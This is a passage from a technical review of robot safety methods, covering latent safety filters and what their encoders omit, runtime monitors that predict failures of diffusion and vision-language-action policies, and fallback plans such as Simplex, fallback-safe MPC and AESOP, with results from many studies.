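| None | 44% / 54% | 55% / 42% |
| Average outcome | 45% / 54% | 56% / 40% |
| Worst of several random samples | 46% / 50% | 46% / 48% |
| LUCID without the ban on unfamiliar states | 0% / 43% | 0% / 11% |
| LUCID | 73% / 19% | 63% / 24% |

Random sampling did poorly because a few samples can easily miss a rare bad outcome when a prediction has many dimensions. The adversary searches for such an outcome directly, but without the ban it found bad outcomes everywhere, and the arm never finished the task.

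LUCID can prevent failures without completing the task. The researchers replayed each of 100 successful human demonstrations under 20 different physical settings. Compared with using no filter, LUCID raised the number of demonstrations that avoided failure in all 20 settings from 10 to 77. The overall success rate hardly changed, from 33% to 34%, while the share of unfinished runs rose from 20% to 55%.

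In a test on a real robot arm, the arm had to slide a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate without flipping it. The researchers varied the friction by putting different tape on the spatula. In replays of 50 recorded trajectories on three surfaces, LUCID reduced the failure rate from 44% to 13%. The researchers also used the adversary to choose among eight action sequences proposed by a vision-language-action policy. Picking the sequence with the best worst case raised the number of successes from 7 to 14 in 20 trials.

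The training method enforces both limits through penalties, so the adversary can still exceed them. Training is also not guaranteed to find the worst permitted outcome. If the adversary is too weak, the filter will overestimate safety, and the error may not show until an accident.

### Early warnings and late evidence

Cao and Bansal describe their method as reactive, because a prediction error appears only after the world has behaved differently from the model. On the slippery patch, the error appeared early enough because the car moved further than predicted in its first step and still had room to steer. The slippery road from the beginning of this report is harder. A car driving towards a wall at a constant 10 m/s moves exactly as predicted, because friction makes little difference until it brakes. If the filter assumes dry-road braking, it doesn't brake until the wall is 10 m away, but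 the car needs 16.7 m to stop. After the first fifteenth of a second of braking, the car is about 4 mm further on than predicted. The error is measurable by then, but it is too late for the car to stop before the wall.

A long period of accurate predictions makes this worse because it shrinks the radius, so the filter is least cautious when the road changes. A higher minimum radius would preserve some caution but cause more interventions on roads where the model is accurate.

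Ensemble disagreement can warn before the action, in time to choose another. UNISafe flagged the forceful throw as unfamiliar and prevented many of the failures. But the warning depends on the action or the latent state being unusual for the ensemble, and on the slippery patch neither was. The two signals fail in different situations, so there is reason to use both. A combined filter could refuse actions on which the ensemble disagrees and widen its search when predictions fail. It would probably also tend to stall, as UNISafe does. Cao and Bansal did not test such a combination.

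Avoiding unfamiliar situations makes most sense where a pause does little harm and an unseen failure would be serious. Worst-case planning suits tasks where the robot must finish the job despite regular variation that its model can represent, such as changing friction. UPSi does both by planning for the worst case only inside the region where its model's predictions have low uncertainty.

The evidence for choosing between them is weak, because every comparison comes from the developers of the method that did best. Frauenknecht and colleagues tuned UPSi themselves but used published settings for XMPSC. Huriot and colleagues call UNISafe potentially too conservative, but they compared ACoFi only with a fixed threshold. Seo and Bajcsy did not compare LUCID with UNISafe. Cao and Bansal included both UNISafe and ACoFi, but they trained both themselves and used the same safety threshold δ of 0.15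 for every filter in the vase task. UNISafe's developers had used 0.05 for Jenga. A higher threshold makes a filter intervene sooner, which may explain part of the stalling.

Prediction error also misses any change that the encoder leaves out of the latent state, because the filter compares only predicted and observed latent states. A larger radius cannot fix this. If the encoder leaves out a crack in a glass, for example, the two states can match perfectly until the glass breaks.

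## What the filter's encoding leaves out

A latent safety filter bases its decisions on the latent state, which keeps only part of what the camera records. If the encoder produces the same latent state for a cracked glass and an intact one, the filter has to make the same decision for both, even though a gripper can safely squeeze the intact glass but would break the cracked one.

The proof is short. Write E(x) for the latent state that the encoder produces in situation x, and r(z, a) for the filter's decision about action a in latent state z. Suppose action a is safe in x but leads to failure in x', and E(x) = E(x'). Then

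r(E(x), a) = r(E(x'), a)

because the inputs are identical. If the filter accepts the action, it allows a failure in x'. If it refuses, it blocks a safe action in x.

Mootz and colleagues point out that this holds for any function of the latent state and the action, including ensemble disagreement and density as well as the safety value. The proof doesn't cover scores that use the camera image directly, such as reconstruction error. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) similarly argues that detectors that measure how far an input's features are from familiar ones will make some unavoidable errors when those features don't separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones.

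A filter's encoder can give a cracked glass and an intact one the same latent state for two reasons. The crack may be on the far side of the glass, so the images are identical and no encoder can separate them. Or the encoder may leave out a visible crack, which a different encoder could keep.

### When watching for longer does not help

A filter can sometimes recover missing information by watching how the latent state changes, but some hidden quantities never affect that state. *Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) gives the example of a pole balancing on a cart that must stay on a 4 m track. The encoder keeps only the pole's angle and how fast it is turning. Without friction, the pole's motion does not depend on the cart's position or speed.

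Two runs start with the pole at the same angle. In one, the cart starts at rest in the middle of the track. In the other, it starts 1.5 m from the middle, moving outwards at 0.5 m/s. The latent states, actions and prediction errors are identical in both runs, but the cart that starts off-centre leaves the track after 1.8 seconds and the other after 9.0 seconds. At five seconds, no monitor of latent states and actions can distinguish the run that has failed from the one that has not.

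A larger safety margin can make up for missing information if the missing information has a limited effect. In another of their examples, the filter reports a margin of 0.5 throughout, while a hidden quantity can lower the true margin by up to 0.4, so the true margin is at least 0.1. If the hidden quantity settles more slowly and can lower the margin by 0.6, the system may already be unsafe while the filter still reports 0.5. If the hidden quantity can grow without limit and keeps lowering the margin, no added safety margin is large enough.

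### Why training can discard a hazard

Some world models learn to predict their own next latent state instead of the next image, and leaving information out of the latent state can make this easier. *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (Toso, LeCun and colleagues, 2026) proves that for some linear systems, training can reach its minimum error even though the encoder drops every direction in which small deviations grow. The usual safeguard, which requires latent states to be spread out, doesn't prevent this, because they can be well spread while describing only the stable part of the system.

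Toso and colleagues add a second training task, inferring the actions in a sequence from its first and last latent states. This encourages the encoder to keep information about whatever the actions can change, but it may still leave out information about an obstacle that the actions cannot move.

Low prediction error is poor evidence that an encoder has kept what matters for safety. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian trained 30 pairs of encoders for the cart-pole task. In each pair, one encoder was also trained to make the cart's position recoverable from the latent state. This reduced the typical error in the recovered position from 13.9 cm to 0.6 cm but did not lower the latent model's measured error. The experiment shows a difference in what a filter could guarantee, but not in how often the cart failed, because the cart stayed on the track in the test runs with all but one of the 60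 encoders.

### Counting the safe actions a filter must refuse

A filter that cannot distinguish safe situations from hazardous ones can avoid the hazards only by refusing safe actions too. Mootz and colleagues measure this loss from recordings. They group similar latent states and actions into cells and label each recorded transition as safe or hazardous. They then calculate the overlap, which is the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains a hazardous one.

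Suppose the recordings contain 100 safe transitions and 20 hazards:

| Cell | Safe transitions | Hazards |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 1 |
| C | 15 | 9 |
| D | 5 | 10 |

A filter that makes one decision per cell and accepts no recorded hazard must refuse B, C and D. It then refuses 30 + 15 + 5 = 50 safe transitions, so the overlap is 50%. It can accept everything in A, so the overlap is the smallest share of safe transitions that such a filter can refuse.

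A single hazard can raise the overlap a lot. If the designer allowed the filter to miss one hazard in 20, it could accept cell B and refuse only 20% of the safe transitions. The overlap also depends on cell size. One cell for all the data would give 100%, while a separate cell for every transition would give zero. The overlap is useful for comparing encoders at the same resolution, but it does not set a minimum for a filter that can make different decisions within a cell.

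### Three encoders in the same maze

Mootz and colleagues used the overlap to compare three encoders in their simulated maze with the ball and the block. Each encoder received two consecutive camera images and the ball's position and velocity. The block was visible only in the images.

- The planner's encoder came from a world model trained without safety labels, using the method of Toso and colleagues.
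- The jointly trained encoder had the same design, but its training also included predicting the safety labels.
- The safety encoder was a separate, smaller network trained only on safety information, and the planner did not use it.

The researchers trained the same type of classifier on each latent state and calibrated its threshold on recorded hazards, with a target miss rate of 2%. All three filters missed about 2% of hazards overall.

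| Encoder | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Block hazards accepted | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's | 0.96–0.97 | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| Jointly trained | 0.94–0.96 | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| Safety | 0.44–0.46 | 16% | 3% | 72% |

The filter that used the planner's encoder accepted so many block hazards because its latent state did not show where the block was. To confirm this, the researchers made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was safe in one and hazardous in the other. The filter with the planner's encoder made the same decision for both scenes in every pair, refusing the action in 484 pairs and accepting it in 116. The filter with the jointly trained encoder was correct on both scenes in 10% of pairs, and the one with the safety encoder in 86%.

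The goal figures come from runs with the planner and count only the 109 episodes in which the block did not cut the ball off from its goal. Without a filter, the planner also reached 72% of these goals, but across all 150 episodes the ball hit a wall in 37% and the block in 11%. With the safety encoder, wall and block contacts fell to 6% and 1% of episodes. With the other two filters, the ball hit a wall in 1% of episodes or fewer, but it failed to reach its goal in more than 60% of the episodes with a reachable goal.

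The safety encoder has a larger advantage when the filter is stricter. At a target miss rate of 0.2%, the filter refused 28% of safe actions with the safety encoder and 67% with the planner's encoder. At a target miss rate of 20%, it refused about 4% with either encoder.

The refusal rates reflect both what information is missing and how well each classifier learned to use what it received. A classifier that received the exact positions of the ball and the block refused 26% of safe actions at the 2% level, more than the one that used the safety encoder. It had all the relevant information but had evidently not learned to use it as well. The study covers only one environment and one world model, and the planner's encoder and the jointly trained encoder each come from a single training run.

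### Hazards that a camera barely shows

In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) studied hazards that an ordinary colour camera shows poorly or too late. In one experiment, a Franka arm held a pan of wax on a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72°C. A filter trained on colour images failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials. A filter that also received infrared images, which show temperature, lifted it every time.

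Before using a filter, a designer can test how much its images reveal about safety. A simple classifier that used the colour images identified overheating with 87% accuracy, but most of the recorded moments were safe, so a classifier could score well while missing much of the overheating. Kim and colleagues therefore estimated how much of the uncertainty about the safety label each type of image removes, which was 22% for colour and 80% for infrared.

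A simulation shows how missing information can mislead the safety policy as well as the filter. A vehicle heats up while it is on a hot area, but in the colour images the damage appears only after it leaves. A safety policy trained on these images learned to stop on the hot area, where the vehicle still overheated but the images never showed the failure. A policy trained on infrared images learned to drive off in time.

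The researchers also trained a world model to reconstruct both colour and infrared images from colour images. With this model, the robot lifted the pan in all 20 trials without infrared input. The estimated information in its encoded images was still low, at 15%. The robot had learned that lifting the pan prevents overheating, but it could not tell when lifting was necessary, so it lifted earlier on average and at more variable temperatures. This worked because lifting is safe whether or not the wax is close to overheating. This kind of training cannot solve the problem when no single action is safe in every situation that looks the same.

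In another experiment, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. The camera could show a spill once it happened but not whether the bottle was full. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the model that used only colour images put the chance of a spill below 20% for more than half of the movements that caused a spill. A model that also used a touch sensor on the gripper's finger made this mistake only once.

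Kim and colleagues then calibrated both filters on those spills, with a target miss rate of 12%. The colour-only filter had to refuse any movement with a predicted spill probability of 2% or more, while the filter with touch could use a threshold of 24%. Calibration made the filters equally safe with a full bottle, where both allowed a spill in 14% of 50 trials. With an empty bottle, where pouring was safe, the missing touch information led to more unnecessary refusals. The colour-only filter stopped the movement in 82% of trials and the filter with touch in 40%.

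### Choosing encoders and sensors

Training an encoder for safety can help when the camera shows a hazard but the world model leaves it out. *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* (Tabbara, Yang et al., 2025) compared fixed encoders with encoders trained further along with the filter. Further training reduced safety violations in 16 of 18 comparisons, but in one driving task it also lowered the success rate for five of the six encoders. Changing an encoder also makes the old dynamics model unusable, because it was trained to predict the old latent states. A separate safety encoder avoids this problem by leaving the planner's world model unchanged.

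Even when the encoding keeps the information, the filter or planner still has to use it when choosing an action. The driving system in *The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap* (2026) avoided none of the obstacles, even though its latent states separated scenes with an obstacle from clear ones.

A safety encoder is particularly weak on unseen failures because it learns from labels of known hazards. In the maze, training on those labels encourages it to keep information about walls and blocks, but not about an oil patch that never appeared in training. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) describes this problem in classifiers, which can discard so much of their input that unfamiliar images produce familiar features. A filter could use the safety encoder for known hazards and a different encoder, or the image itself, to detect unfamiliar scenes, but Mootz and colleagues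 did not test this combination.

If the sensors do not record a hazard, changing the encoder cannot help. The designer can add a sensor, as in the wax and rice experiments, or have the filter assume that a hazard may be present. *OcclusionCBF* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) takes the second approach for robots that move among obstacles they cannot see. Its filter predicts where a hidden obstacle could be and keeps a backup manoeuvre clear of that space. The guarantee against collisions holds only if the obstacle moves in a way the prediction covers, so it does not extend to a person who runs out from behind a parked van faster than the designer allowed for.

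## Runtime monitors that predict a policy's failure

A runtime monitor watches the task policy and raises an alarm when the run looks likely to fail. It does not choose another action, unlike a safety filter, which needs a model of what each action leads to and a safety policy that can take over. Developers can often build a monitor from successful runs alone.

In this research, a failure is usually any run that does not complete the task within a time limit. A toppled tower and a badly folded towel both count. An alarm therefore means the policy will probably not complete the task, which may or may not be dangerous.

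Many monitors exploit how diffusion policies and vision-language-action policies plan. The policy outputs a chunk, a short sequence of future actions. The robot executes the first part, and the policy then generates a new chunk from the latest camera image. If a chunk has 16 actions and the robot executes 8, the last 8 actions of the old chunk cover the same time steps as the first 8 of the new one. A monitor can examine the policy's input images, its output actions, or how well successive chunks agree where they overlap.

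### Unfamiliar observations

*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes FAIL-Detect and uses it to compare several warning scores. The most consistent score uses only the observations, which combine features of the camera images with the robot's own state. A network learns to turn observations from successful runs into random noise centred on zero. It tends to map an unfamiliar observation to a point far from zero, and the squared distance from zero is the score. This avoids computing the observation's probability, which requires an integral that is hard to estimate when an observation consists of hundreds or thousands of numbers. At each point in the task, the alarm threshold is the average score of successful runs plus a margin set by conformal prediction.

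In simulation, robot arms put a square nut on a peg, passed a hammer from one arm to the other, moved a can and assembled a frame. In some tests, the camera rose 10 cm partway through, as if bumped. Policies trained by flow matching, a relative of diffusion, did 1,000 test runs per task under familiar conditions and 2,000 with the moved camera. Diffusion policies did 125 and 250 runs, respectively. A real two-armed robot folded a towel and wiped up a spill, with 20 or 50 runs per test.

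Average balanced accuracy was about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot, compared with 50% for guessing. These averages use whichever score did best in each setting, so a designer who had to choose one in advance would probably do worse. Xu and colleagues plot detection and false-alarm rates for each task but give no overall figure for either. A monitor with a balanced accuracy of 76% could catch 90% of failures and flag 38% of successes, or catch 62% of failures and flag 10% of successes.

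False alarms were a particular problem when the real robot faced an unfamiliar starting condition, such as a crumpled towel. The policy still folded the towel in more than half of the runs, but with thresholds calibrated only on familiar starts, the monitor sometimes flagged nearly every successful run. The researchers also tried calibrating on successful runs from the new conditions, but for the crumpled towel they had only 13 runs to set the width of the band, and a 5% error level requires at least 19.

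### Scattered actions as well as unfamiliar observations

The crumpled towel example shows why an unfamiliar observation is weak evidence of failure. FIPER, the monitor in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, raises an alarm only when the observations are unfamiliar and the policy's actions are scattered at the same time.

FIPER uses two networks to measure how unfamiliar an observation is. The first has fixed random weights, and the second is trained to copy the first's outputs on observations from successful runs. Their outputs differ more on observations unlike the training data, and the size of the difference is the unfamiliarity score.

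To measure scatter, the policy generates between 30 and 256 chunks from the same observation. For each future moment, FIPER divides space into cells, finds the share p of the samples in each cell, and computes the entropy

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Suppose a gripper can pass an obstacle 10 cm to the left or 10 cm to the right, and half the samples take each side. The variance is 100 cm², but the entropy is only 1 bit because the samples form two tight groups. If the samples instead spread evenly over eight neighbouring 1 cm cells, the variance is only about 5 cm² but the entropy is 3 bits. The entropy score is therefore lower for a policy with two good options than for one with no clear plan. FIPER adds up each score over a sliding window of recent steps so that a single odd image does not raise an alarm.

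| Task | Test runs | Failures caught | Successes flagged | Average alarm time, as a share of the time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks (simulated) | 400 | 75% | 43% | 0.32 |
| Stacking blocks (simulated) | 800 | 84% | 38% | 0.28 |
| Pushing a T-shaped block (simulated) | 300 | 98% | 56% | 0.32 |
| Folding a rope into a pretzel (real) | 20 | 100% | 30% | 0.33 |
| Pushing a chair (real) | 20 | 100% | 7% | 0.27 |

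On average over the five tasks, FIPER caught 92% of failures and flagged 35% of successful runs. This average gives the 20 chair runs as much weight as the 800 stacking runs. If all the runs are pooled, FIPER caught roughly 86% of failures and flagged 42% of successful runs, as estimated from the policies' reported success rates. FAIL-Detect's score caught fewer failures on the same tasks, 55% on average, but flagged only 16% of successful runs.

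FIPER's figures come from a sensitive threshold that has no conformal guarantee. With a conformal band, it flagged 16% of successes but caught only 72% of failures, and it raised its alarms later. With the sensitive threshold, letting either score raise the alarm caught every failure but flagged 95% of successes. The researchers chose each method's window length and threshold type by its results on these same tasks, so performance on a new task could be worse.

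### Erratic motion and confident mistakes

A policy can also fail while all its samples agree, for example by putting an object down in the wrong place. The entropy is then low, so FIPER would not raise an alarm. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) calls this a progress failure, in which successive plans agree but the robot gets no closer to finishing because it stalls, drifts away or confidently does the wrong thing. The paper distinguishes this from an erratic failure, in which the policy keeps changing its plan and the robot may jitter or knock things over. Its monitor, Sentinel, has a detector for each.

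STAC, the detector for erratic failures, compares the overlapping parts of successive chunks. It compares groups of samples because two single chunks can differ by chance. The distance between the groups is close to zero if half of each group passes an obstacle on the left, but large if all the old samples go left and all the new ones go right. STAC adds up these distances over the run and raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold calibrated on successful runs.

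A stalled robot produces almost the same plan every time, so its STAC score stays low. Sentinel therefore also sends a video of the run so far to a vision-language model, along with the task description, the elapsed time and the time limit. The prompt instructs the model to reason about the robot's progress and then classify the run as fine or failing. GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to reply. Agia and colleagues accept this delay because progress failures rarely need an immediate response.

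The first test of both detectors was a simulated task in which two mobile arms close a box and most failures are erratic. STAC caught 99% of failures and wrongly flagged 6% of successes, while the vision-language model caught 77% and wrongly flagged 9%. In tests designed to produce progress failures, STAC caught only 44%. Adding the vision-language model raised this to 93% and increased false alarms by seven percentage points.

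The real-world test was a chair-pushing task, with ten successful and ten failed runs. STAC caught eight of the failures, the vision-language model caught nine, and the two together caught all ten, with one false alarm. Ten failures are too few to establish a high detection rate, because a monitor that catches 75% of failures would still catch all ten about one time in 18.

Both detectors performed worse when other researchers tested them. On FIPER's five tasks, STAC caught 52% of failures and flagged 17% of successes. FIPER attributes this to moments when a policy commits to one of several good options. Before the robot reaches an obstacle, half of the samples may go left and half right. A moment later they all go left, so the distance jumps although nothing is wrong. STAC was also slow in the FAIL-Detect experiments, taking 1.45 seconds per step compared with about 0.04 for the observation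 score.

*Guardian* (2025) tested Sentinel's video questions with GPT-4o on three sets of real robot recordings. GPT-4o correctly judged whether a step had gone wrong 80%, 76% and 66% of the time. With a plain prompt, it did as well or better, at 80%, 77% and 79%. Newer vision-language models may be more accurate, but a designer would have to measure this on the robot's own task.

### World models as monitors

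A world model can also serve as a monitor without a safety value or a safety policy. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* uses one to monitor a two-armed robot that plugs in cables in a data centre. The model learned only from normal runs. It works on images compressed by a pretrained NVIDIA network, so it needs fewer than 600,000 trainable parameters. At each step it predicts a mean and a spread σ for every number in the next latent state, and the warning score is the average σ.

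The test set had seven normal runs and nine failures, most of them dropped cables. The monitor caught 95.1% of failures and flagged about 12% of normal runs, averaged over 32 ways of choosing the calibration runs. The false-alarm rate is very uncertain because it varied across those choices with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points. A technician steered the robot remotely in all of these runs, so the experiment does not show how the monitor would perform with a learned policy.

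Surprisingly, the score rose before failures in these runs, even though a single network's σ estimates noise and nothing in the training directly makes it rise in unfamiliar situations. The score also rose during harmless attempts to grab a cable, which were rare in the training data. In a separate simulation, recolouring the object the robot was pushing raised the score too, and the researchers acknowledge that harmless visual changes could cause false alarms.

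Predicted uncertainty worked better here than prediction error, which caught 87.5% of failures. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* favours a score that measures how plausible the observed outcome is under the model's whole predicted distribution. Error against a single prediction penalises harmless variation, and predicted uncertainty does not account for what actually happened. If the model predicts that a thread will fall either left or right, a fall to the left is normal even if the single prediction was a fall to the right, but a snapped thread is not. The study also notes that some faults, such as a frozen camera image, need only a simple dedicated check.

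### Reading the policy's internal features

Generating dozens of chunks at every step is too slow for real-time control with a large vision-language-action policy. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) instead uses quantities that the policy already computes or that take one extra pass through the network.

Either of two detectors can raise the alarm. The first measures how far the features just before the policy's output layer are from the training data. It uses the Mahalanobis distance, which divides each deviation by the usual spread in that direction. For example, a deviation of 1 adds (1/2)² = 0.25 to the squared distance if the feature normally varies by 2, but (1/0.1)² = 100 if it normally varies by 0.1. The second detector compares the overlapping parts of successive action chunks, as STAC does, but with only one sample each. It divides the difference by the size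 of the movement and smooths it heavily over time, so that one legitimate change of plan has little effect.

Tests of the monitor used two policies, π0.5 and X-VLA, on six real tasks with about 80 runs each. The main score combines precision (the share of alarms that are real) and recall (the share of failures caught), and a perfect monitor scores 1. On a block task with π0.5, chunk agreement scored 0.95 and feature distance 0.73. On a drawer task with X-VLA, chunk agreement scored 0.83 and feature distance 0.90. The combination of the two scored 0.81 on the block task and 0.91 on the drawer task, so it guards against relying on the wrong detector but can do worse than the better one alone.

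Neither detector is designed to identify a robot that is stuck in a familiar scene with a steady plan. To address this, *Progress Probes P²* (2026) uses a linear formula to estimate task progress from π0.5's internal activations. The formula needs only successful demonstrations, and the monitor raises an alarm when the estimate departs from the expected progress. This could replace Sentinel's vision-language model and avoid its long delay, but it may be weaker at detecting confident mistakes. If the policy's features represent the wrong cup as the right one, the estimate may rise normally while the robot fills the wrong cup.

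Other monitors of this type use recorded failures. *SAFE* (2025) trains a network of one or two layers on a policy's last-layer features from both successful and failed runs. A single network covers several tasks, and the paper also tests it on tasks missing from its training data.

### How early the alarm comes

A monitor is most useful if its alarm comes while the failure is still avoidable, but these studies provide little evidence on whether alarms come that early. Xu and colleagues measure alarm times from the start of the run. In their examples, the alarm came as the nut slipped from the gripper or the hammer fell. Agia and colleagues state that Sentinel detects failures as they happen and is not designed to predict them. In the data-centre example, the uncertainty rose sharply before the robot dropped the cable, but the study gives no lead time in seconds.

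FIPER aims for early warnings and reports an average alarm time of 30% of the time limit. The robot may have less time to react than the remaining 70%, because the decisive mistake may happen long before the limit. In the chair task, where the limit is 22 planning steps and an average run lasts only 8, an alarm at 27% of the limit comes after about 6 steps.

They also propose a measure that rewards early alarms. A correct alarm scores 1 minus the fraction of the time limit already used. The final score is the average of two quantities, the mean alarm score over failed runs and the fraction of successful runs with no alarm. FIPER gets 0.65 and FAIL-Detect's observation score gets 0.60. These results look better than they are, because a monitor that flags every run at the first step gets 0.5, as does one that catches every failure at the last possible moment and raises no false alarms.

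Recorded failures can help a monitor learn the early signs of failure. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) trains on labelled stretches of a run just before a failure. At the same false-alarm rate, this increased early detection by up to 30% over the best learned alternative. Calibrating on recorded failures also lets the method bound the share of failures it misses. On new tasks, its bounds on missed failures and false alarms held in up to 86% of runs, compared with at most 21% for the alternatives. However, the method needs annotated data, in this case 3,180 episodes.

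### How many alarms are real

When few episodes fail, most of a monitor's alarms can be false. The same is true of alarms about single steps when unfamiliar steps are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of episodes fail, and that a monitor catches 90% of failures but also flags 10% of successes. In 100 episodes, it raises on average 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 correct alarms and 0.1 × 95 = 9.5 false ones, so only about one in three alarms is correct.

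A smaller share of a monitor's alarms are correct when failures are rare, but tests often hide this problem because they contain so many failures. In Sentinel's chair test, half of the runs failed, and ten of the eleven alarms were correct. If only 5% of runs failed, the same detection and false-alarm rates would make about one alarm in three correct. At that failure rate, FIPER's average detection rate of 92% and false-alarm rate of 35% would make about one in eight correct.

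Suppose a robot in the made-up example abandons the task at every alarm, and always does so safely and in time. Failures fall from 5 to 0.5 per 100 episodes, but completed tasks fall from 95 to 85.5. The robot leaves 14 tasks unfinished to prevent 4.5 failures, which is worthwhile only if a failure is more than about three times as bad as an unfinished task. It clearly is if the failure injures someone, but probably isn't if the robot just folds a towel badly.

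An automatic takeover can itself cause failures. If it causes one in a share x of the 14 cases, the total is 0.5 + 14x failures per 100 episodes. This exceeds the original 5 once x is above 32%, which is also the share of alarms that are real. An abrupt or untested manoeuvre could therefore make the robot less safe than it was without the monitor.

A second check before the takeover would remove many false alarms. If it had the same 90% and 10% rates and its errors were independent of the first check's, about 4.05 correct alarms and 0.95 false ones would remain, so about four in five alarms would be correct. Missed failures would rise from 0.5 to 0.95. In practice, the errors are unlikely to be independent, since the same odd image can cause both checks to err. A check can also take time (GPT-4o needed 14 seconds to judge a video), and the robot needs something safe to do while it waits.

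## Fallback plans: stopping, moving to safety and asking for help

A fallback plan is what a robot does when its task policy has become unreliable. For the plan to be valid, the robot must be able to carry it out from wherever it is when the alarm sounds, and then stay safely in the state it ends up in until someone helps it or it gets better information. The plan must also not depend on whatever has just failed, so a drone whose camera has stopped working cannot use a plan that needs the camera to find a landing spot.

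Stopping, the obvious fallback, is not always safe. A drone that switches off its motors in the air falls. It can hover only while its battery lasts and it can estimate its position, and it can land, but not on a busy road.

A driverless car on a motorway can stop in its lane, where a lorry may hit it from behind. The hard shoulder is safer, but to get there the car has to detect the shoulder and the traffic beside it, which it may not be able to do if its cameras have failed. Engineers use the term "minimal risk condition" for the stable, stopped state that a car enters when it cannot or should not finish its trip. Some risk remains, and how much depends on where the car stops.

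A robot arm can hold a full cup still for a long time, but it can spill the drink by stopping too quickly. If the arm moves at 0.5 m/s and stops in 0.1 seconds, it decelerates at 5 m/s², which tilts the liquid's surface by about 27° (the angle whose tangent is 5/9.8). In a cup 8 cm wide, the liquid rises about 2 cm at one edge, so it spills if the rim is only 1 cm above it. Braking at 1 m/s² raises the liquid by 0.4 cm, but the arm then needs half a second and 12.5 cm of free space to stop.

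### A simple controller behind a complex one

Engineers were pairing complex controllers with simple, trusted ones long before they used neural networks for control. In this pattern, known as the Simplex architecture, the complex controller normally runs the machine. The simple controller performs worse, but engineers can test it thoroughly or prove that it works. A switching rule hands control to the simple controller while it can still keep the machine safe, so no error in the complex controller can make the machine unsafe.

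A safety filter has the same structure. But when its safety policy is a neural network, the backup is no longer simple enough to verify, which removes much of the reason to trust it.

The pattern also assumes that the switching rule and the simple controller have accurate information about the machine's state. Many robots get their position or the location of obstacles only from a neural network that interprets camera images. If that network fails, even a verified backup controller may lack the information it needs to steer.

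### Keeping a fallback within reach

*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) addresses this problem by separating the information a robot has in normal operation from the information it still has after its vision fails. The paper's drone, for example, estimates its position by camera but measures its tilt and speed with internal sensors, and the fallback may use only those sensors.

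The designer defines a recovery set, a group of states in which the robot can stay safe using only the surviving sensors. A drone that has landed in a field is in such a set, because it needs no obstacle detector to avoid a mid-air collision. The method then keeps a path to the recovery set open at all times:

1. At each step, the planner computes a task plan and a fallback plan that ends in the recovery set. The fallback must work for every position error and gust of wind within stated limits.
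2. Both plans must begin with the same action, and the robot executes it.
3. If the monitor raises an alarm at the next step, the robot carries out the rest of the fallback plan. Otherwise, it computes two new plans.

Because the shared action is also the first step of the fallback, the robot can always complete the rest of the fallback after taking it. Model predictive shielding uses a similar argument, but it only accepts or rejects what the task policy proposes. Here the planner can change the task plan to keep a fallback available.

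In one simulation, a drone crossing a road was allowed to land on either side but not on the road. It kept a landing on the near side within reach, then slowed down, and crossed only after finding a path that put a landing on the far side within reach. A second drone, which looked for a fallback only after its vision had failed, came down on the road. Both simulations gave the planner a perfect monitor, so they tested only the planning.

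A more complete test used a simulated aircraft taxiing along a runway. A neural network trained on 40,000 images from clear mornings estimated the aircraft's position, and rain or snow could begin during the run. The fallback was to brake to a stop. The researchers calibrated the alarm on 100 runs, using the moment when the position estimate first became too inaccurate. If n of those runs contain such a fault, the chance of missing a fault in a new run is at most δ + 1/(n + 1), where δ is the risk level the designer chooses.

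With the overall risk limit set at 10%, the aircraft never left the runway in 900 test runs. More than 80% of the runs in which it braked would otherwise have ended in failure. But the test and calibration runs drew their weather from the same mixture, so the bound does not cover a new cause of bad estimates. The simulation also counts a stopped aircraft as safe, but it would not stay safe for long on a runway where other aircraft are landing. And once the robot has started its fallback, this method does not let it return to the task.

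### Leaving time for a slow decision

Robots often have several possible fallbacks, and choosing between them can require common sense. A drone should divert if its landing pad is on fire, but not if an unfamiliar keyboard is lying nearby. A large language model can often tell these cases apart, but it takes seconds to answer, and by then a moving drone's fallbacks may no longer be feasible.

*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) presents AESOP, a system that combines a fast check for anomalies with a slower choice of response. In the fast check, an object detector lists the objects in the camera image, and a small language model turns the list into a string of numbers called an embedding. Lists with similar meanings get similar embeddings. If the new embedding is too far from all those recorded in normal operation,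 the system raises an alarm. A larger language model then assesses whether the anomaly is dangerous and, if so, selects a prepared fallback.

While the larger model works, the planner keeps every recovery region within reach. It computes a path to each region and requires all the paths to be identical for the longest time the model might need. For example, if a drone can land in a car park or a field and the model may take up to 1.5 seconds, the two paths are the same for the first 1.5 seconds and then separate. The drone usually slows down during this period because a slower drone can still reach more places. If the model's answer arrives in time, the planner guarantees that the drone can reach the region the model chose.

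The drone reached the chosen region in all 500 simulated scenarios. It reached the region in 23% of scenarios with the 2023 method, which keeps a fallback within reach but does not account for the model's delay, and in 15% with a planner that looked for a path only after the danger was confirmed.

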